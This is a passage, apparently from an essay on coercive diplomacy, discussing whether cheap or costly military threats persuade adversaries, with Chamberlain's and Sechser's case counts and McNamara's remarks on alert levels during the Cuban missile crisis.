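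Costlier signals may not persuade adversaries either. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that American threats had become less effective because drones, contractors and allies had made force cheap for the United States. She counted successes in six of eleven Cold War cases (55 per cent) and two of eight later ones (25 per cent). Sechser doubts three of the Cold War successes, including the threat that Dulles gave to Nehru. If those three count as failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27 per cent, almost the same as the later one, although nineteen cases are too few to settle the matter. He also asks why an adversary would doubt that a country will use force if using it costs so little.

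The danger depends largely on which military measures replace words. Raising the alert level of forces at home can be visible and expensive without putting troops at the border. During the Cuban missile crisis Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told colleagues that the Soviets would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. Washington could stand those forces down in stages as the crisis eased. An armoured division on a disputed border is a clearer warning, but the other side has to prepare for an attack before it knows whether the division is only a signal.
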